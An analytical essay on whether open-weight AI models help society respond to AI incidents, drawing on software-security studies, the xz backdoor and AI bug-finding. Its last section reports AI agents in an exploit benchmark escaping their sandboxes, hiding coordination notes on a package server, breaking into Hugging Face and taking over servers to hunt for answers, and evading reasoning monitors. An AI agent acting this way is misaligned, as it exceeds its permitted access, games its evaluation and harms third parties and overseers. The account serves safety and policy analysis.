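# Do openly available AI models help society respond to AI incidents?

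## The terms and the argument from open source software

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Several of the most capable models of 2026 are open-weight. The strongest of them are the Kimi models from Moonshot AI and the GLM models from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), both Chinese companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet.

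People who favour open release usually mention research, competition and privacy, but they also say it helps in emergencies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that defenders who can inspect, adapt and run a model on their own computers respond to incidents faster and depend less on a few closed providers. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Programmers have long made a similar argument that when everyone can read a program's source code, more people find its faults and more people can fix them. Whether this also holds for models depends first on what a person gets when they download one.

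### What an outsider can do with a model

An outsider might want to do roughly five things with a model. Querying it means sending it text and reading what comes back. Self-hosting means running it on computers one controls. Altering it usually means fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. Inspecting it means looking at its weights and at the activity inside it while it works. Retraining it means building it again from its original data and code, perhaps with something changed.

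A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's service. The developer of a fully open model publishes the training data and training code along with the weights.

| | Query | Run | Alter | Inspect | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Yes, on the provider's terms | No | Only if the provider sells fine-tuning | No | No |
| Open-weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the training data | No |
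| Fully open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the training data | Yes, given enough computing power |

The vocabulary is not settled. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls any model under an approved open source licence "fully open", whatever else the developer holds back. The stricter usage in the table suits questions about incidents better, because a licence does not help anyone trace a fault to the data that caused it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, and that many releases called "open source" include neither. They also doubt that licence terms restrain anyone much. Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work even though its licence prohibited military use.

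A model can move down the table but not back up, because a developer can't take released weights away from anyone who has a copy. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) recorded that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot kept the promise. This permanence partly helps responders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can host such models privately, and that no provider can change or discontinue a model they rely on. But the developer also loses its means of controlling the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone with the weights can easily switch off the filters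 that shipped with a model, and that no one can monitor its use centrally.

### Incidents, and the roles a model plays in them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes, or nearly causes, harm or unauthorised access. Many incidents involve an agent, which is a model that has been given tools and a task and takes many actions without a person directing each one. A responder is anyone who works to detect, analyse or stop an incident or repair the damage, including the victim, the model's developer and outside investigators. Responders rarely have the same access to systems and information.

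Suppose an AI agent has broken into a company's payroll server. Detection is when someone notices or an alarm goes off. Forensic analysis uses logs and other traces to reconstruct what the intruder did, reached and took. Containment limits the damage. The company can protect its own systems, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords, or somebody can stop the agent itself, which requires control over the computers where it runs. Finding the cause means learning why the agent did it. Someone may have told it to, its training may have rewarded breaking in, or its tools may have given it access it should never have had. Repair removes the cause. For ordinary software this means a patch, a change that removes a fault and protects only those who install it. For a model it may mean further training or new safeguards. These stages overlap, since it makes sense for a company to cancel stolen passwords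 long before it understands what happened.

In an AI incident, an open model can be the responder's tool, the system that misbehaves, or the attacker's tool. Openness has different effects in each role, so it helps to consider them separately. The following cases are invented.

*The responder's tool.* Suppose a hospital finds strange logins in its patient records. The logs contain pieces of the intruder's attack code, along with patients' names, which the hospital is not allowed to send to an outside company. A technician pastes some of the code into a hosted model, but the model or its provider judges the request dangerous and refuses it. The provider has a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted users a hosted model that refuses less often, but vetting takes a week. The hospital instead uses an open-weight model on its own machines to go through the logs overnight. Openness helps the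 hospital here, and it would help just as much if the intruder had used a closed model.

When an AI system misbehaves, openness speeds up the search for a cause but makes containment and repair harder. For example, a shipping firm might build a purchasing agent on a downloaded model, and the agent might start placing orders with another firm's credentials. Investigators can load the same weights, replay the same inputs and examine what happens inside the model. With a hosted model, they would have to ask the provider. But if thousands of other firms run copies of the downloaded model, nobody has a list of them, and the developer can't switch the copies off or push a correction to them.

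An open model can be the attacker's instrument. Suppose an extortion gang downloads the model the hospital used, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals, and uses it to attack dental practices. No provider sees the gang's requests, and there is no account to close. Openness has harmed the dental practices in this case, although the same release saved the hospital a week.

### The argument in four premises

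Advocates seldom set the argument out in full. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

1. In software, openness speeds defensive response.
2. Open weights give responders the same powers over a model that source code gives them over a program.
3. The lack of those powers is what slows the response to AI incidents.
4. What responders gain from open release exceeds what attackers gain from it, plus the cost of losing control over the model.

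The conclusion is that open-weight release leaves society better able, on balance, to respond to AI incidents. The premises have different roles in the argument, but people often present evidence for one premise as if it supported the whole argument.

The claim about software concerns speed, so testing it requires measuring the time from the discovery of a fault to a patch, in open and closed programs of similar size, with faults of similar severity and maintainers with similar resources. Resources matter since a rich company that publishes its code may patch quickly because it has money, whether or not its code is open. Studies would also have to track when users install the patch. If the claim turned out to be false, the argument would lose its precedent, but open models might still help responders for other reasons.

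The analogy between weights and source code looks weaker than its popularity suggests. A programmer who reads source code can find the faulty line, change it and have a fair idea of what the change will do. Weights have no such lines, because training produces them much as compiling source code produces a program. The nearest counterpart to the source code is the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models do not release. Tse and colleagues, who favour openness, concede that weights alone do not allow anyone to reproduce the training. But fine-tuning does give people who have the weights a way to change the model's behaviour that the owner of a compiled program lacks. Settling the matter would require a record of cases in which outsiders with the weights found the cause of a misbehaviour and removed it without breaking something else, ideally alongside cases in which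 outsiders tried the same with a hosted model and failed.

The argument depends heavily on an easily overlooked premise, that response is slow because responders lack the powers that open weights give them. Even if those powers are real, they arrive too late to matter if the typical delay comes from nobody noticing the agent for two months, or from a company withholding the news. Testing the premise requires incident timelines that show the hours spent on each stage and the reason for each delay. One such case is documented in some detail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open-weight model did the forensic work. A single incident can prove that lacking these powers sometimes slows response, but it cannot show how often.

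The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of the gains and losses. Makers of open and closed models both accept that releasing a model can help responders and can also increase harm. The framework by Tse and colleagues lists faster incident response as a benefit, and removable safeguards and the developer's loss of visibility as risks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes closed models, judge in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but add that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. No one can directly observe the two numbers needed to compare the gains and losses: how many attacks the release enabled or made more harmful, and how many incidents it helped responders handle better.

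Testing predictions can partly get around this problem. Lambert (2026), a writer sympathetic to open models, discusses one such prediction in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Earlier that autumn, he had argued that those who warned of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but admitted to being nervous. But even a clear outcome would test only how much open models help attackers, so a year without catastrophe would not show that responders had gained anything.

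### How far open models trail closed ones

The gains on both sides depend on how good the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them about three months behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. He takes an open model's score on a general index of ability, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached that score, and counts the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI used a different index and found a similar lag, averaging four months since January.

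Open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, the field that matters most for intrusions. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months on 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison came before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

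In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and its networks have no active defenders. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become more capable.

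All of these figures may understate how far open models lag. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a responder may well face an agent built on one of those. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. These estimates may be out of date, but the difference between them is a reason for caution about any single number.

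AISI regards the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But a responder who depends on an open model has to work with a tool that is months behind the best closed models. A shorter gap would therefore give that responder a better tool but leave defenders less time to prepare.

### Why "downloadable" does not mean "usable"

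*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, and the model needs them in fast memory while it runs. Large models run on accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre accelerator introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 35 of them, with no room left for the logs it has to read. Storing each number in half a byte reduces this to 18, though it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, and newer chips with more memory reduce the count further. Even then, running the model requires a machine room and someone who knows how to operate it.

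Tse and colleagues cite this burden as a reassurance, because the largest open-weight models demand so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse them. The same reasoning applies to defenders. A large technology company can host Kimi K3, but the dental practice cannot.

Each way around the problem has a drawback. A responder can rent accelerators by the hour and keep control of the model, but then the evidence sits on someone else's machines. Querying an open-weight model through its developer's service is cheap. At list prices, AISI put one long run on its simulated network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for the closed models it compared them with. But the provider can then see the data and refuse the request, as with any hosted model. Downloading the model only after a break-in would also delay the response,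 since 2.8 terabytes take more than six hours over a one-gigabit line.

The remaining option is a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, an August 2025 analysis found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If that pace has held, a small organisation can run a model roughly as good as last year's best on a desktop computer, provided it has set the machine up in advance.

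## Whether open source code is repaired faster

The case for open models relies on the claim that defenders respond faster to faults in ordinary software when everyone can read the source code. To respond to a fault, someone must find it, someone must write a patch, and everyone who runs the program must install the patch. Different people usually do these three jobs.

Source code clearly helps people find faults. A researcher who has the code can search it for a known type of mistake, while one who has only the finished program must feed it odd inputs and watch for crashes, or take it apart. Source code also helps people write patches. Whoever finds a fault can send a correction to the program's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, and can still fix their own copy if the maintainers do nothing. It is less clear whether source code helps get patches installed. A hospital running last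 year's version stays exposed until it updates, which depends on staff, testing and whether updates arrive automatically. A large vendor of closed software may even get updates installed faster, since it can push them straight to its customers' machines.

### Many eyes on both sides

The programmer Eric Raymond summarised the argument that open source code is repaired faster as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) contrasts this with a sceptic's question about whether anyone is reading the available code. A driver for an obscure smartcard reader, for example, may go unread for years, even in a project with thousands of contributors.

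Attackers can also read open source code. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally. He developed the argument further in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

Anderson starts from a reliability model that engineers use. Each bug has its own small chance *E* of turning up in an hour of testing, so the chance that it is still hidden after *t* hours is e^(−*Et*). Testers find the common bugs early. The many rare ones that remain together make the program fail at a rate of roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. As a rough rule, a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

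Now suppose that every bug is λ times harder to find without the source code. (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature systems.) Say that *K* is 10 and the defenders have tested for 10,000 hours. If the code is open, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a hole. If it is closed and λ is 4, the defenders have found only as many bugs as they would have in 2,500 hours of open testing. More holes remain, and an attacker with the source code would find one in about 250 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either and works four times as slowly, so λ cancels out and finding a hole again takes about 1,000 hours.

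Anderson argues that a vendor gains no lasting advantage by letting only its own staff test with the code. When tens of thousands of outsiders try an early version, their testing soon outweighs that of a few dozen employees, even if the code makes each employee a hundred times as effective.

The result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and follow the same distribution, that people come across them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. The last assumption sets the time between discovery and repair to zero, so the theorem is hard to use on either side of an argument about speed of response. It is about finding bugs, and leaves open whether open projects write patches faster or whether anyone installs them.

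Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and most of the later paper lists ways they fail. Some of these failures favour open code. Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work, and users of open programs may be better at reporting problems. His own team had often seen security vendors keep quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act, and one vendor spent a whole grace period arguing over which department was to blame. He also noticed that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing. Linux seemed to be compensating with either better code or more effective testing.

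In other ways, closed code has the advantage. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source code for places where it might work, but trying it on Windows requires building test cases. Attackers can also see from the source code which parts are new, and most bugs are in new code. Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, so the dull parts of an open program may get less attention from them than from a hostile government.

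In one of Anderson's examples, defenders are at a disadvantage whether the code is open or closed. A system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one of them, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of having removed that bug first. Only data can show which of these effects matter most.

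### How long faults stay hidden

Serious flaws in open source code can last for years, which is evidence against the idea that having many readers gets bugs found quickly. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, over 7.5 years and fifteen versions. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were "foundational", meaning they were already in the first version studied. The median foundational flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. This is a minimum because the study did not count any time a flaw had existed before that version.

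Schryen thinks this result seems to refute Raymond, and it certainly counts against Raymond's slogan. But the study included no closed system, so it doesn't rule out that a closed operating system of the same age would have kept its flaws for five years.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covered far more programs, with 4,080 fixes for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open source projects. Li and Paxson dated each flaw by finding when the lines of code changed by the fix had last been edited before it. This gives a minimum age, because someone may have edited those lines for another reason after the flaw was introduced. Even so, in half of the projects the typical flaw had lasted more than 438 days, and a third of all the flaws were over three years old. One flaw in the login system Kerberos had been there for 21 years.

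Severe flaws did not surface sooner than mild ones (the correlation between severity and lifespan was −0.06). Lifespan varied much more by type of flaw. The median was 230 days for SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands into a web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. Li and Paxson suspect that web flaws are found early because thousands of visitors come across them and because they sit in small, easily understood pieces of code. If so, people find many of these bugs by using the software rather than reading its code, and they can do that with closed programs too.

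In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If they do, more searching would produce more patches without making the program much safer. But Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both programs had become less vulnerable with age. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code, which suggests that the improvement comes at least partly from fixing old mistakes. Both programs have capable, long-standing teams, so they may have improved more than open source software usually does.

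### How soon the patch comes

The best evidence that open source code is repaired faster concerns the time vendors take to write and release a patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT, a centre that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, and SecurityFocus, a public database of them. It found that open source vendors released patches sooner than closed source ones, and that all vendors moved faster on severe flaws. It also estimated that disclosing a flaw to the public made a vendor who had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of patching on any given day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

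The effect of disclosure doesn't depend on whether the source code is open, because anyone can publish a flaw in a closed program and put the same pressure on its vendor. Programs were not randomly assigned to be open or closed, so differences in size, budget or type of product could explain some of the gap between open and closed vendors. The data are also at least sixteen years old.

Schryen found no such gap. He compared eight open and nine closed packages, all widely used, and chose them so that most could be compared with a rival of the same kind, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer, Apache with Microsoft's web server, and OpenOffice with Microsoft Office. He counted each package's published vulnerabilities, noted how severe they were, and checked which still had no patch by the end of February 2009. Firefox 2 had more vulnerabilities than Internet Explorer 7 (167 against 74), but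 OpenOffice had fewer than Microsoft Office (19 against 99). Schryen warns against reading much into such counts, since more people look for flaws in popular programs. The closed packages had somewhat more severe flaws, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the median open package, 17.6% of published vulnerabilities remained unpatched, compared with 30.4% in the median closed one, but the closed packages varied more widely. Microsoft had left 4% unpatched in Office 2003, about a third in its two operating systems, half in its web server and two thirds in its browser and email program. The open packages ranged from 12% to about 26%. Schryen concluded that how well a vendor patches depends on its individual policy, and that open development at most seems to prevent extremely bad behaviour.

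The disagreement with Arora and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they measured how soon a patch arrives, while Schryen measured whether one had arrived by a fixed date. Schryen left out speed because he did not trust the disclosure dates in his database. If two vendors each fixed 80 of their 100 flaws within a year, one typically in ten days and the other in sixty, only Arora and colleagues' method would show the difference.

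Schryen's study could also easily have missed a real difference. It compares packages rather than individual vulnerabilities, so it has only seventeen data points, and six of the nine closed source packages come from Microsoft. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out a modest advantage for open source, and its medians differ in the same direction as Arora's result.

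Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has newer figures. The team gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Schoen (2022), a team member, counted 376 flaws reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, of which vendors had fixed 351. The averages below come from MyBroadband's *Linux developers faster at fixing security bugs than Microsoft and Apple* and Slashdot's *Linux Developers Patch Bugs Faster Than Microsoft, Apple, and Google, Study Shows*.

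| Vendor | Source code | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Open | 25 |
| Google | Mixed | 44 |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | Open | 46 |
| Apple | Mostly closed | 69 |
| Microsoft | Mostly closed | 83 |
| Oracle | Mixed | 109 |
| Others, mainly open source groups | Mostly open | 44 |

The order favours open source, but the Linux figure rests on only 25 reports, against 96 for Microsoft and 85 for Apple. Averages from so few reports can vary widely from year to year. Desde Linux's *Linux vulnerabilities are the fastest to fix* gives Google's averages as 53, 22 and 49 days in three successive years. It also relays Project Zero's warnings that the differences may not be significant and that its researchers choose their own targets. Linux is also not a typical open project, because large companies pay many of its developers. A small library with one unpaid maintainer has far fewer resources,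 even under the same kind of licence.

Across all vendors, the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. Every vendor in the table, including the closed ones, faced the same threat of publication if it missed the deadline. The drop fits what Arora and colleagues found about disclosure, though the figures cannot show that the deadline caused it.

### From the patch to the user's machine

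Open development can reveal a flaw to attackers before users have installed the patch. Developers usually work in a public repository, an online store of the code that records every change. When they fix a flaw there, anyone can read the change, work out what was wrong and attack the people who still run the old version. Li and Paxson found that developers had committed nearly 70% of the fixes before the flaw became public, and more than half of them over a week before. They estimated that in many cases an attentive attacker would have a head start of weeks to months.

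The delay arises because few open projects can send updates directly to their users. The rest put the fix into their next scheduled release, and distributors such as Debian and Red Hat then pass it on. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a closed program, but only once the vendor ships the new one, when customers can already install it. Li and Paxson measured the opportunity for attackers but did not count how many took it.

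Some patches also fail. Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes left part of the hole open and about 5% broke something else. Incomplete fixes in their sample took a median of half a year to complete. Such failures give users a good reason to hesitate before updating. There is no matching estimate for closed software, so this shows only that a patch doesn't always repair the flaw.

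Sam Ransbotham of Boston College compared attacks on open and closed source software, LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reported in 2010. He analysed 400 million alerts recorded over two years by the intrusion detection systems of 960 companies, all clients of one security firm. Attempts to exploit open source flaws came about three days sooner, and their penetration rate, a measure of how widely they spread, was roughly 50% higher. He also found that attackers seemed to learn from the defenders' detection signatures, the patterns these systems use to recognise attacks.

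Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected within days in Aitel (2010), *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*. He pointed out that one heavily exploited bug in WordPress, the open source blogging software, could change the overall result. Microsoft also bundles many fixes into a monthly release, so an attacker needs to build an exploit for only one of them, while open projects publish fixes one at a time and each may attract its own attack. The alerts also leave out attacks on flaws that nobody yet knows about. These are good reasons to doubt the 50% figure but weaker reasons to doubt the direction of the result, since Li and Paxson later described how open repositories could give attackers a head start.

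Three days is short compared with the patching figures. If an open project patches a month sooner than its closed rival and attacks begin three days sooner, users who update promptly are better off with the open program, while those who update once a year are slightly worse off. The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different flaws and measure time from different starting points, but it shows how much the value of a quick patch depends on how soon users install it.

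### The xz backdoor

The xz case in 2024 involved all three jobs within a few weeks. xz is a small data-compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in late 2021, and within little more than a year the project's lone, overworked maintainer was sharing control with them. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a hidden backdoor. On certain systems, it let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines.

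Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the PostgreSQL database and had no role in xz, found the backdoor on his own initiative. While measuring the database's performance, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, and then to a build script that appeared in the release files but not in the public repository. The script unpacked malicious code from what looked like test data. Freund published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release.

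Both advocates and sceptics of open source can cite the case as support. The malicious code sat in the public repository disguised as test files, where the many people who could inspect it missed it, and distributors accepted the new versions. Freund found the backdoor because logins were slow, and he would have noticed the same delay in a closed product. Seven years earlier, Li and Paxson had warned that a subtle backdoor would probably survive for a long time, with code review as the only barrier. This one was found sooner, but few people would have investigated a half-second delay.

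Because xz was open source, Freund could trace the slowdown to its cause without asking anyone. With a closed library, he would have had to send the vendor a vague complaint about speed, and in this case the person reading it might have been the attacker. Instead, he could bypass the xz project and give the Linux distributors a full explanation.

Writing the repair took almost no time, because the distributors went back to an older version. At first they could not be sure which older versions were safe, because the attacker had been contributing for so long, and the xz project released a clean new version only at the end of May. Installing the repair was also easy, but this had little to do with openness. The bad versions had reached mainly test releases and fast-moving versions of Linux, whose users got the repair quickly because they update often, which is also how they had got the backdoor.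 People on slower, stable releases had never received it. If Freund had looked into the delay a year later, the backdoor might have been on a large number of servers that their owners rarely update, and installing the repair would have taken much longer than writing it.

The case also involves two kinds of openness. Freund could investigate because the code was public, but Jia Tan got in because the project accepted changes from strangers, which a project can refuse while still publishing its code.

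### When AI finds the faults

In 2026 finding flaws became much cheaper. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic and Mozilla published that spring. Anthropic spent under $20,000 running its Mythos Preview model a thousand times to search for flaws, and got several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, examined nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code in two weeks and produced 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious.

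Someone had to separate the 22 real vulnerabilities from the other 90 reports. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that this might cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or roughly $250 to $2,500 per real vulnerability. They assume that an expert charges $100 to $250 an hour and needs half an hour to two hours for each report, since nobody published the actual figures. Even on modest assumptions, checking reports can cost as much as finding the vulnerabilities, and someone must still write the patch, test it, ship it and get users to install it.

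Mozilla coped well with the bugs that AI found. It reported that Mythos had found 271 for the Firefox 150 release, 180 of them highly severe, and in April it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It had paid staff and an existing system that creates test cases, removes duplicates, tracks each bug and checks patches before release. Most open source projects have nothing comparable. A volunteer who receives a plausible report has to work out whether an attacker can control the input, which versions are affected and what the fix might break. Dismissing a false report can take as long as confirming a true one. Pesoli and colleagues expect this work to become the main limit on open source security, because AI increases the number of reports but not the number of maintainers.

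Pesoli and colleagues have a strong argument but little measurement to support it so far. Nobody has published the average wait for a report to an open source project before and after these models arrived, or counted the reports that maintainers never get to. Pesoli and colleagues ask AI developers to start publishing figures such as the hours that maintainers spend on review. Firefox shows that a well-funded open project can handle hundreds of findings in a month, but it is little evidence of what a library with one maintainer can do.

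Installing patches has not become easier either. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security firm VulnCheck, which recorded 884 vulnerabilities that were first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day they were published. The other 71% were first exploited later, when organisations had a public warning to act on. Faster discovery does not help an organisation that was already behind on its updates, and it may even hurt, because attackers can use each new patch to locate the flaw it fixes.

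AI could also change Anderson's calculation, in which λ is how much harder it is to find a bug without the source code. If models become good at reading compiled programs, λ falls towards one, and closed vendors lose whatever protection secrecy gave them. Until then, anyone can use a model to search an open program for bugs, while a closed vendor can search its own code privately and fix what it finds before disclosing it. An open project gets more helpers and more attackers, and whether it benefits overall depends largely on whether someone has time to handle the bug reports.

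### What the premise supports

When a program's maintainers have time to act, publishing its source code lets outsiders trace a fault and offer a repair without the owner's permission, and such projects probably release patches somewhat sooner than closed vendors do. This is a narrower premise than the one advocates of open models usually start from. The evidence for faster patches is one large but old study and a few recent averages, none of which controlled for the vendors' resources. None of this evidence suggests that users of open software install the patches any faster.

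Releasing a model's weights does not by itself create these conditions. Weights have no faulty line that an outsider could correct, and the developer may have no team to review proposed repairs. The largest effect measured in this literature, by Arora and colleagues, came from disclosing flaws, which does not require open code. A developer of closed models could publish what went wrong in an incident and come under the same pressure to fix it.

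## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published timelines of who noticed what and when. These timelines make the break-in the best available test of the claim that responders are slow because they lack the abilities open weights would give them.

### The warnings at OpenAI

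The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters it puts on its products. It kept them in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct connection to the internet. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

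The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other. But their sandboxes could all reach one internal server, which supplied software packages, and from May onwards agents left notes for each other there. Some also found ways to reach the internet through the server. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access in late May.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. On 5 July the responders took the server offline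 and revoked the agents' credentials. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way onto the internet.

METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, traces the intrusion to runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. Stopping the June run on 27 June would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had also kept the evaluations off until it understood what the agents had been doing.

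OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI used it on many training runs but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the version it had deployed by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The break-in and the two disclosures

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. On Saturday 11 July agents used such credentials, together with previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets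 and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents took little that belonged to Hugging Face's customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test. The agents also gained nothing from the theft. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it.

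Hugging Face uses a language model to sort real security signals from daily noise, and this system flagged the intrusion. But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the system did not rate the alarm as serious enough to page the on-call staff, which delayed the company's response. The agents kept working through the weekend. Their last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That action came about 45 hours after their first command on a Hugging Face server.

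The agents came from a developer that was running its own closed models with the safeguards turned down. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when it told the public about the intrusion on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It supposed that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. On 19 July a security tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents had by now gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs without suspecting any link to Hugging Face. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them.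 Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its intruder had stolen them. While investigating, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was the attacker by trying to help Hugging Face.

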